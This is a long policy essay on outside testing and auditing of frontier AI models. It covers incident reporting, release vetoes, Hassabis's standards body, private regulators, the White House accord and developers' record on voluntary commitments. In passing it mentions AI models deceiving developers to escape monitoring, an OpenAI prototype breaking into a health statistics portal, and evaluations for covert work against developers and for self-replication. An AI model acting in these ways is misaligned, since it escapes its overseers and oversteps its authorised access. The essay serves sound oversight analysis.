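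The reporting duty is narrow. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. The incident in which an OpenAI prototype broke into an Australian health statistics portal might not have qualified.

The proposal is more tentative than the essay about the power to stop a release. It offers policymakers "a range of options" and says they could begin with a lighter version. In the main option, an agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports or evaluations, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer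 fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

Several optional safeguards would restrain the agency. It might have to sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself, and it could be barred from acting on its own opinion of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions through expedited court review. These limits would make favouritism harder but the evaluator's judgement crucial. If the developer and a lenient evaluator both called a model safe, an agency that disagreed might have no grounds to act.

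The proposal also differs from the aviation model in timing. An aircraft maker needs the FAA's approval before a new airliner carries passengers. Anthropic's text requires regular outside evaluation, but it does not clearly require the evaluator to finish before each release, so a developer could release a dangerous model and face the consequences afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan as letting the government block or reverse deployments that fail. That description fits the essay better than the proposal, which leaves the choice to lawmakers. The proposal still goes further than the plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot block a release.

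### Releases that nobody can undo

Penalties after release come too late if the damage is permanent. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, made that point at the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December 2026. She said "released models cannot be recalled" and called release "a one-way door". She also warned that increasingly autonomous tools, arriving at a time of international tension, may bring "unprecedented danger" (Metreweli 2026, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, official transcript).

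She asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release, to put defenders first when a model has serious offensive abilities, and to keep a human at the decision point as systems become more autonomous. Lin notes that test timing matters especially for open-weight models. If researchers find a dangerous ability after release, the developer can issue a fix, but anyone who downloaded the earlier version can keep using it.

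Release is easier to reverse when a model stays on a company's own servers. The Commerce Department forced two such models off the market in June. But withdrawing a model does not undo an attack that someone has already carried out with it, so testing before release still has an advantage for these models.

Metreweli's speech supports early testing more directly than mandatory testing. She made requests of developers, which is compatible with the position Reynolds took the next day, when he rejected a legal duty. She also called for cooperation with China on testing, incident reporting and crisis hotlines, but announced no agreement or timetable, as Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) points out. The AI Security Institute's budget matters to anyone who wants governments to do the testing, and according to Constantin, Metreweli said the institute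 receives 0.004% of global AI spending, or one dollar for every $25,000.

### A stricter gate in California

Some advocates outside the industry want developers to have to pass an audit before releasing a model. They would start in California, where the state would set a safety standard and an independent auditor would check each model against it. The developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a defined limit, and would have to delay the release if the evidence was weak. A regulator could stop the release of any model that fell short of the standard, and developers would have to report incidents after release.

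This design puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Anthropic's main option requires the agency to identify a violation. Supporters also expect it to produce better tests. They argue that aviation, medicine and nuclear power lacked mature safety science when regulation began, and that companies developed it because they needed approval. That may be right, but a regulator still has to decide what to accept in the meantime. Advocates have not settled which harms, at what probability, should stop a release, so the standard is mostly a procedure with no defined threshold for approval.

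They chose California because most leading American developers are based there and because other states have previously copied its car emissions rules and SB 53. Support for compulsory audits extends well beyond this group. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want them, though lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. The record of state legislation is less encouraging for a strict requirement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

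### Does a mandate favour the companies that ask for it?

The main argument against mandates is that a large developer that asks for costly rules may gain from them, because its smaller competitors can afford them less easily. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes 10% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales, but 0.1% for one with $50 billion. Established companies also have the staff to advise the regulator, so the rules may come to resemble what they already do. Anthropic already lets METR review its risks in much the way its proposal would require of everyone, so a mandate would probably cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing.

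Supporters reply that high thresholds exempt small firms. Under Anthropic's proposal, a start-up with $100 million in AI revenue and a $300 million research budget would have no new duties, regardless of which models it trained. The Californian plan would at first cover only the ten to twelve largest developers, those that spend roughly $10 billion or more a year on AI research and development. Neither plan would cover universities, or companies that only build products on someone else's model.

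This answers the objection for start-ups and academics, but less well for the companies most likely to threaten the leaders. A serious challenger at the frontier may well spend over $1 billion a year on research long before it makes a profit, and Anthropic's threshold would then cover it. The $10 billion threshold leaves challengers more room but gives less protection. Anthropic itself expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and a company could then build one while still exempt. The Californian plan would therefore extend its coverage when a smaller developer shows a dangerous ability, releases a capable open-weight model or has a documented case of misuse. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

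Anthropic's motives are hard to infer from its support for a mandate, because a company might ask for one either to burden its competitors or because it already paid for careful testing and was tired of competing with others that didn't. But Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Its proposal would not protect companies that comply from lawsuits under state law, and the power to stop a release would apply to Anthropic's own models. A company interested only in keeping competitors out would have little reason to include these terms, since all of them could cost it money.

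The risk that mandatory evaluation entrenches established companies also depends on what the rules require. Publishing test results costs a challenger little compared with training a frontier model. A requirement to pass tests before release could hurt it much more, because a company with a single product earns nothing while it waits for approval, but an established competitor can keep selling its previous model. Fixed deadlines for the evaluator would reduce that disadvantage, as would a standard that regulators could loosen or tighten when the evidence changed.

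## Schemes that combine voluntary and mandatory testing

Most of the serious American proposals of 2026 fall between voluntary testing and mandatory approval. By mid-July, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all called for outsiders to examine frontier models before public release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Only Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency to have the power to block releases from the start. The other schemes postpone that power, give it to private bodies, or leave it out.

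### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed a scheme that starts as voluntary and later becomes mandatory. He wants the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

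The body would choose benchmarks and a threshold score. A model that reached the threshold would count as a frontier model, and its developer would submit it for review up to 30 days before release. Staff, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security was at stake, would test it for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and other high-risk fields. They could also look for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get round its guardrails. Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer can train a model to do well on known tests.

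Unlike a threshold based on computing power, one based on benchmarks would catch a dangerous model that was trained with little computing power. But a developer doesn't know the scores until the model exists and somebody runs the benchmarks. While the scheme is voluntary, a company could avoid the frontier label by not sharing its model before release. Hassabis expects few to do so because the label would be a "prestige kind of asset", as he told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. That prestige may attract a young company looking for investors, but it is less likely to persuade a well-known developer that expects a bad result.

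The plan would impose none of the four duties in its first stage. In the second, it would impose the strictest, requiring a frontier model to pass the body's assessment before anyone could deploy it in the American market, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open or closed. It seems possible to add an intermediate step, in which Congress would make developers give access immediately but wait to require that models pass the tests. Requiring access takes much less confidence in the tests than requiring models to pass them.

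*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the plan's supporters. It also reports that David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred the plan to direct government control. Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal for a body under the SEC. Hassabis hoped the body he proposed would be operating before the end of 2026. In September, however, the White House produced an accord that relied instead on the companies' own controls and auditors.

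### Who would decide that the tests work

The second stage would begin once the assessment protocol "is shown to be effective and robust". Hassabis does not say who would judge that, or on what evidence.

The standards body would know its tests best, but it would be judging its own work, and developers on its board could delay a decision that would bind them. The SEC has no particular expertise in testing AI. Congress would probably have to act in any case, since a private body has no authority of its own to stop companies from selling a product. FINRA's power over brokers, for example, rests on a federal statute.

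Choosing the evidence is just as difficult. A few years without a disaster would show little, because few models will be dangerous enough to expose a bad test. If evaluators examined *n* dangerous models and caught every one, the share they would miss could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence, which is about 14% for 20 models. Researchers could get more trials by deliberately training a dangerous skill into some models, hiding it, and asking evaluators to identify those models. If evaluators caught all of 300 models with a planted skill, the upper limit would fall to 1%. But a planted skill may be easier to find than one that emerged unplanned in training, so the decision would still require judgement.

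If nobody is responsible for making that decision, the second stage may never come. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the seven companies that made promises to the White House in July 2023 intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. No lasting federal rules on testing have followed.

Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now directs research at the safety non-profit LawZero, said he understood the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Hassabis writes that formal rules "could quickly follow", and that the body could tighten its demands if the danger grew, even coordinating a slowdown among developers. But nothing in the plan would make anyone carry out these intentions. A statute could set a date when passing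 becomes mandatory unless the supervising agency publicly finds that the tests aren't ready, so the agency would have to defend any delay.

### Private regulators under licence

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators to supervise AI developers. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and the regulators would have to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy supervision from a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and any that missed the government's targets could lose their licence.

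In this scheme, developers must accept a regulator from the start. The regulator's rules determine whether a developer must also run particular tests, publish results or pass before release, though a regulator would need access to do its job. The developer pays. If its model does badly, the regulator uses the powers its licence gives it, and the government steps in only if the regulator is too lax.

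Private regulators would address two problems that defenders of voluntary testing raise. They could change their methods without waiting for a legislature, and they could pay enough to hire people a government agency cannot afford.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by setting targets and checking whether regulators meet them. That could work well for frequent, visible harms such as fraud by chatbots, but it works badly for catastrophes. If one occurs every 20 years, officials can't tell from the accident record which regulator was careless in the meantime. They would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was meant to save them from hiring.

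The market would also be small. If a dozen developers shared four regulators equally, each regulator would have three clients, and losing one would cost it about a third of its income. A regulator in that position may not be much more independent than one the developers own.

### Legal protection for certified developers

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the CAISI testing window, proposed making private regulation optional for developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers who apply. Certified developers would gain protection from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse their models. SB 813, a Californian bill introduced the same year, also offered certified developers some protection in court.

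Under a scheme that offers legal protection to certified companies, a company that stays out has no obligations under it. A company that joins must meet the certifier's standard to keep the protection, but it can still sell its model if it falls short. Legal protection gives developers a stronger reason to take part than good publicity does, and it is worth most to those with the most to lose in court.

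Liability protection for certified developers also reduces the share of the damage that a developer expects to pay, which supporters of mandates already consider too small. If a developer would otherwise bear 10% of a $10 billion disaster and the protection halves that share, its expected bill falls from $1 billion to $500 million. The public gains only if the certifier's standard prevents more harm than the threat of paying the other $500 million would have. Supporters of the protection can reply that courts act after the damage and judge case by case, while a certifier can demand a fix beforehand. The exchange looks more reasonable the more the standard requires beyond what developers already do.

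The government could withdraw a careless certifier's authorisation, and the certifier's clients would then lose their protection too. That gives developers a reason to avoid the laxest certifier. But if two certifiers split the industry evenly, withdrawing one authorisation would expose half the frontier developers to lawsuits at once. The certifiers would know that officials might hesitate to do this.

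### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The main difference from Amodei's plan is that the evaluator cannot block a release. A developer that received an alarming report could still release the model unless some other authority stopped it.

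There are reasonable arguments for not giving evaluators a veto over releases. A false alarm from an immature test could keep a useful model off the market for months, and a veto would expose the evaluator to lobbying it would otherwise avoid. Even without a veto, an evaluator's report can have consequences if officials have other means of stopping a release. After the Commerce Department froze two Anthropic models in June, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to government-approved partners, hoping to avoid the same treatment, according to Axios.

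Altman has separately proposed an American-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies and countries. According to Axios, those that complied would gain access to frontier models and markets. Failing certification could therefore cause a company greater losses than a bad report from a domestic test.

An evaluator without a veto depends on others reading its findings, so its freedom to publish matters a great deal. When METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the final model, to a version without guardrails, and to the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

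An earlier case gives some idea of what such approval can change. In its review of OpenAI's methods for testing the open-weight gpt-oss models, METR (2025) reported that it did not change its conclusions after OpenAI read the draft, though OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an unpublished version of a paper. METR had cited that version when discussing how the company followed up one of its recommendations. The edit was small, and readers know about it only because METR disclosed it. A law modeled on OpenAI's approach would need to give evaluators a right to publish adverse findings, because otherwise the developer could block publication, without which their work has no force.

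### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a one-page agreement with President Trump. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that its title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also uses that name.

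The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which SpaceX owns. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text. CAISI's testing agreements cover a different group, which includes Microsoft but not Meta or Nvidia.

The accord has four layers. Companies are to put controls in place that monitor what their models can do and how they behave, give an internal team enough authority to deal with the risks it finds, have outsiders assess whether the controls work, and let an independent committee of the board review the findings and the response. In September they set no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

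- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

All of this is voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if no one had examined a model yet. Still, the accord should put auditors inside these companies a year before the Illinois audit requirement takes effect.

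The accord does not make any of the four duties binding. If an auditor finds a serious problem, the company decides what to do and its board committee reviews that decision. Under state law, California might be able to fine a company that included the accord's audit in its published safety framework and then skipped it. A company could avoid that risk by leaving the audit out of its framework.

Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". He argued that their businesses were at stake if something went wrong, which is the argument from reputation again. But competitors are badly placed to enforce the accord because they can't inspect one another's unreleased models. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected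 the approach and told NPR that reducing the harm from AI requires "robust legal liability" and regulation.

Critics also have reason to worry about who wrote the accord, because companies that draft their own obligations are unlikely to include a penalty. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea and circulated the draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support, according to people who spoke to Semafor and Politico. Zuckerberg responded that the accord is "a start" that the whole industry could accept. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but said it left questions open.

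It is unclear whether anything will follow the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. Unlike Hassabis's plan, the accord names no condition that would trigger a second stage.

On 16 November OpenAI announced voluntary agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it presented as part of its commitments as a signatory to the accord. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developer, and will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind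 a conclusion, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

These terms protect readers more than a standard non-disclosure agreement does. Mowshowitz welcomes them but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The terms also come from one company's negotiations, and another signatory could meet the same deadline by hiring a firm to read its policies for a week.

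Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identified that gap a month before the deadlines appeared. The accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to judge them, or accept a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. Her point still holds, because it is easy to check that the one-page accord lacks these definitions.

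### When the tested company pays

Developers pay for their own evaluation in nearly all of these schemes, either directly or through a body they fund together.

| Scheme | Binding duties | Who pays the evaluator | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body, first stage | None | Mostly developers, by funding the body | The developer may still release the model |
| Hassabis's body, second stage | To give access and to pass | Mostly developers, by funding the body | The developer may not deploy the model in the US |
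| Regulatory markets | To accept a licensed regulator, which sets the rest | The developer | The private regulator acts under its licence |
| Certification for legal protection | None | Probably the developer | The developer goes without the protection |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No duty to satisfy the evaluator before release | The developer, if OpenAI's current practice continues | The evaluator cannot block the release |
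| White House accord | None | The developer | The developer decides and its board committee reviews |

An evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to soften its reports. Suppose it expects $20 million in future fees from one client, and an honest but harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. That report would cost it $10 million on average. If a softened report has a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the evaluator $30 million in other business, softening costs only $3 million on average. In general, the honest report is more profitable when *q* × *R* > *p* × *F*, where *q* is the chance of exposure, *R* the loss from exposure, *p* the added chance of losing the client, and *F* the client's future fees.

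The closest precedent is the credit-rating business, in which bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom have been AI advisers in the US government (at the National Security Agency and NIST), point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that this arrangement undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They consider a body like FINRA reasonable but doubt that independent board members alone would protect it, because their interests can shift over time. FINRA itself has faced complaints that it is too lenient with the firms that fund it.

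Hassabis defends industry funding because the body would need enough money to hire world-class experts and pay for large-scale computing, and taxpayers have not offered that much. He told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board. Pooling the money also helps, since no single developer could dismiss the evaluator. But the developers could still cut the budget together, and they share an interest in tests that most models pass.

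Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work instead. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards that define a safe or properly tested model. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, which has less effect on the verdict. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND, would carry out the evaluations. Complete separation would be hard to maintain because, as they acknowledge, the companies now employ many of the experts. But it would protect the most important decision, which is where to set the standard.

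A developer can punish an evaluator by refusing it access to the next model, as well as by cutting its funding. Access today usually requires the developer's consent for each release. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose tying several years of funding to several years of access, including access to models the developer uses only internally, so that the developer could not quietly withdraw either. Their proposal would lower *p* even while the developer kept paying.

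OpenAI already has a rule that its assessors' compensation, in money or subsidised computing power, never depends on their results, according to the marketing firm Stan Ventures. This prevents OpenAI from paying for favourable results, but assessors may still be influenced by the hope of another contract. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying one assessor, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work intended mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which is some evidence of independence, but few evaluators could afford to do the same.

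A government could remove most of the conflict of interest without spending much public money by charging every frontier developer a fee, pooling the money, and having an agency choose the evaluator for each model. Anthropic's suggestion of assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases is similar. An evaluator that the developer can't choose or dismiss has much less to fear from writing a harsh report, though its staff may still hope for jobs at the company later.

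## Have developers kept their voluntary commitments?

Researchers can now check whether developers have kept some of the promises they have made since 2023. The leading American developers run tests and mostly disclose that they do, but they have been less willing to let outsiders see the results. Many of the other companies that signed commitments have published little or nothing.

### The White House commitments

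*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check. It scores the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The paper splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the pledge, and scores every company on each one, giving 480 scores. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

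The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but the results section gives 23%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which the researchers list among the companies with no points in one place and give full marks in another. With only 16 companies, that one change moves the average by six percentage points.

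The scores for red-teaming and public reporting matter most for evaluation. Companies averaged 35% on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find what harm it can do. Seven of the 16 companies documented red-teaming by their own staff, and eight documented red-teaming by outsiders. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered all the risks named in the pledge, which include biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias.

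The average for public reporting was 64%, but only five of the 16 companies reported safety evaluations. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they would probably have done without a pledge because, as Wang and colleagues point out, companies have commercial reasons to publish capabilities.

The table shows the six highest-scoring companies, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

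| Company | All indicators | Red-teaming | Public reporting | Reported safety evaluations | Shared non-public information with government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 71% | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 86% | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 71% | No | No |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 86% | Yes | No |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 71% | Yes | No |
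| All 16 companies | 53% | 35% | 64% | 5 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

These six companies earned 12 of 18 possible red-teaming points, and the other ten earned 5 of 30. The 53% average therefore reflects companies such as Adobe, IBM and Salesforce more than the developers whose models worry governments most. Using it as the grade for frontier AI is unfair to the leaders, who averaged 74%. But Microsoft and Amazon earned only one red-teaming point each, though neither lacks money or staff.

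### What the scores leave out

This method treats a lack of public evidence as a failure to keep a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. A company that red-teamed every model but kept the results private would have honoured its red-teaming commitment and still scored zero for it.

The method can also score companies too generously. The researchers relied on what companies wrote about themselves and gave points for meeting a minimum standard. Fourteen companies got full marks on the four indicators for watermarking and tracing AI-made audio and images, many of them because they don't make models that generate audio or images. Without those indicators, the overall average falls from 53% to about 47%.

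Many scores were also hard to decide. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%, before the whole team settled the rest. Two people flipping coins would agree on about 50%, so the actual agreement was about halfway between chance and full agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's vague wording. One commitment, for example, is to "empower" trust and safety teams, with no explanation of what that involves.

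Some signatories may not have had a model that the pledge covered. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model released by then, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, whichever version the company had signed.

A larger gap is that nobody can tell from the scores what companies would have done without the White House pledge. OpenAI had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023, four months before signing the pledge, so it might have earned its perfect score for red-teaming anyway. Companies in the first group of signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the second, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the pledge better.

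To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would have to score the same companies on documents from before July 2023, then do the same for developers that never signed, such as xAI. The pledge probably helped if signatories improved much more than the others. Equal improvement in both groups would mean something else was responsible, such as customers' demands or fear of regulation.

### Publishing a safety framework

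The promise companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 is easier to check. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, they would publish a safety framework showing how they had met their commitments. The deadline was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that other organisations later joined the original 16, bringing the total to 20.

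*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a safety framework, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, the paper's latest count.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* already listed twelve companies in March 2025, so the total had not risen in the nine months after the deadline. Companies that intended to publish apparently did so by the summit or soon afterwards, and the others had little reason to hurry once it was over.

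The fairest single figure for compliance is 60 percent, or 12 companies, but it depends on what counts as a framework. Counting IBM's summary of its existing AI governance and Samsung's framework for AI that runs on devices would raise the total to 14. Excluding xAI, whose document was still a draft in March 2025, would lower it from 12 to 11. The other companies on METR's list without a framework were Inflection, the French developer Mistral and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

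All five developers that now have agreements with CAISI had published something, which supports the idea that concern for reputation influences well-known companies. It seems to have had less effect on Zhipu, MiniMax and Mistral. Yet all three build large general-purpose models and release open weights, which makes testing before release especially important.

A published framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its commitments, because the company that wrote it can change it. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development from its framework.

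In China, 17 companies signed a pledge in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, which found that only three of 13 developers had published results from risk evaluations. The other ten may still have kept the pledge, since a developer can assess a model without publishing the results. DeepSeek, for instance, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without releasing the findings.

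### Early access for government testers

The promise to give governments early access was vague from the beginning. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* says developers agreed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to open their models to Britain's AI Safety Institute for testing before deployment. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* describes the commitment more weakly, saying eight companies agreed to "deepen" access to future models. A company that went from no access to one week's access to one model would have kept the second promise but perhaps not the first.

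In April 2024, five months after the summit, Politico reported that most leading developers had not let the institute test their new models before release. Google DeepMind had given it some access. Anthropic's Jack Clark told Politico that testing before deployment was difficult to put into practice. The institute was new, and developers had to work out how to share an unreleased model securely. This explains a delay, but the companies had taken credit for the promise in the meantime.

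Access improved later that year. The British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, then tested an upgraded version and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart. By December 2025, the British institute had evaluated more than 30 models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the American institute, CAISI, until May 2026, by which time it had completed more than 40 evaluations, The Next Web reported.

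These totals show that companies do give voluntary access and that this access has grown, but they are poor measures of whether companies keep their promises. Some of the models were already public when the institutes tested them. CAISI, for instance, needed no cooperation from DeepSeek to evaluate its models, because anyone can download them. The British and American totals also overlap because the institutes tested some models jointly. Most importantly, neither total counts the major releases that the institute missed.

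A developer could submit nine of its ten released models for testing and still leave out the one its own staff found most alarming. The public can't tell whether this has happened if an institute publishes only the number of models it has tested.

### When was Gemini 2.5 Pro released?

In the White House commitments, Google promised to publish reports, including the safety evaluations it had conducted, for all significant new public releases that the commitments covered. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, but did not publish a model card, a short document on a model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. The full technical report followed in June, when the model became generally available.

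Google told TechCrunch in early April that it hadn't published a model card because the release was experimental. Critics replied that the public was already using the model. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told Time that it was meeting its public commitments and that the AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5.

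Both sides can find support in the pledge, because it didn't define a public release or set a date for the report. But Google's reading would let a company delay disclosure for as long as it called a product "experimental". A model poses the same risk to the public whatever its label, so the critics have the better argument about the purpose of the pledge. Their claim that Google failed to test the model is weaker, because a late report on safety tests is still evidence that the tests took place.

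A more carefully worded pledge could have prevented the dispute. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies publish a progress report, for instance six months after signing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, ties the publication of test summaries to a model's release, which leaves less room for such disputes.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

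An external evaluator can have access to a company's model and still learn little about it. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to assess the model's AI research abilities, with its reasoning visible (METR, 2026). METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR wrote the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

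METR's next project was much more thorough. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

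METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

One of the main measures was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

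Deciding between these explanations would require the underlying evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

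Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. Competitors would want details of how a company accelerates its research, and publishing them could make the whole industry move faster. Anthropic had already explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people, so it would show this information to evaluators and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, and no other outside expert can check METR's interpretation against the evidence.

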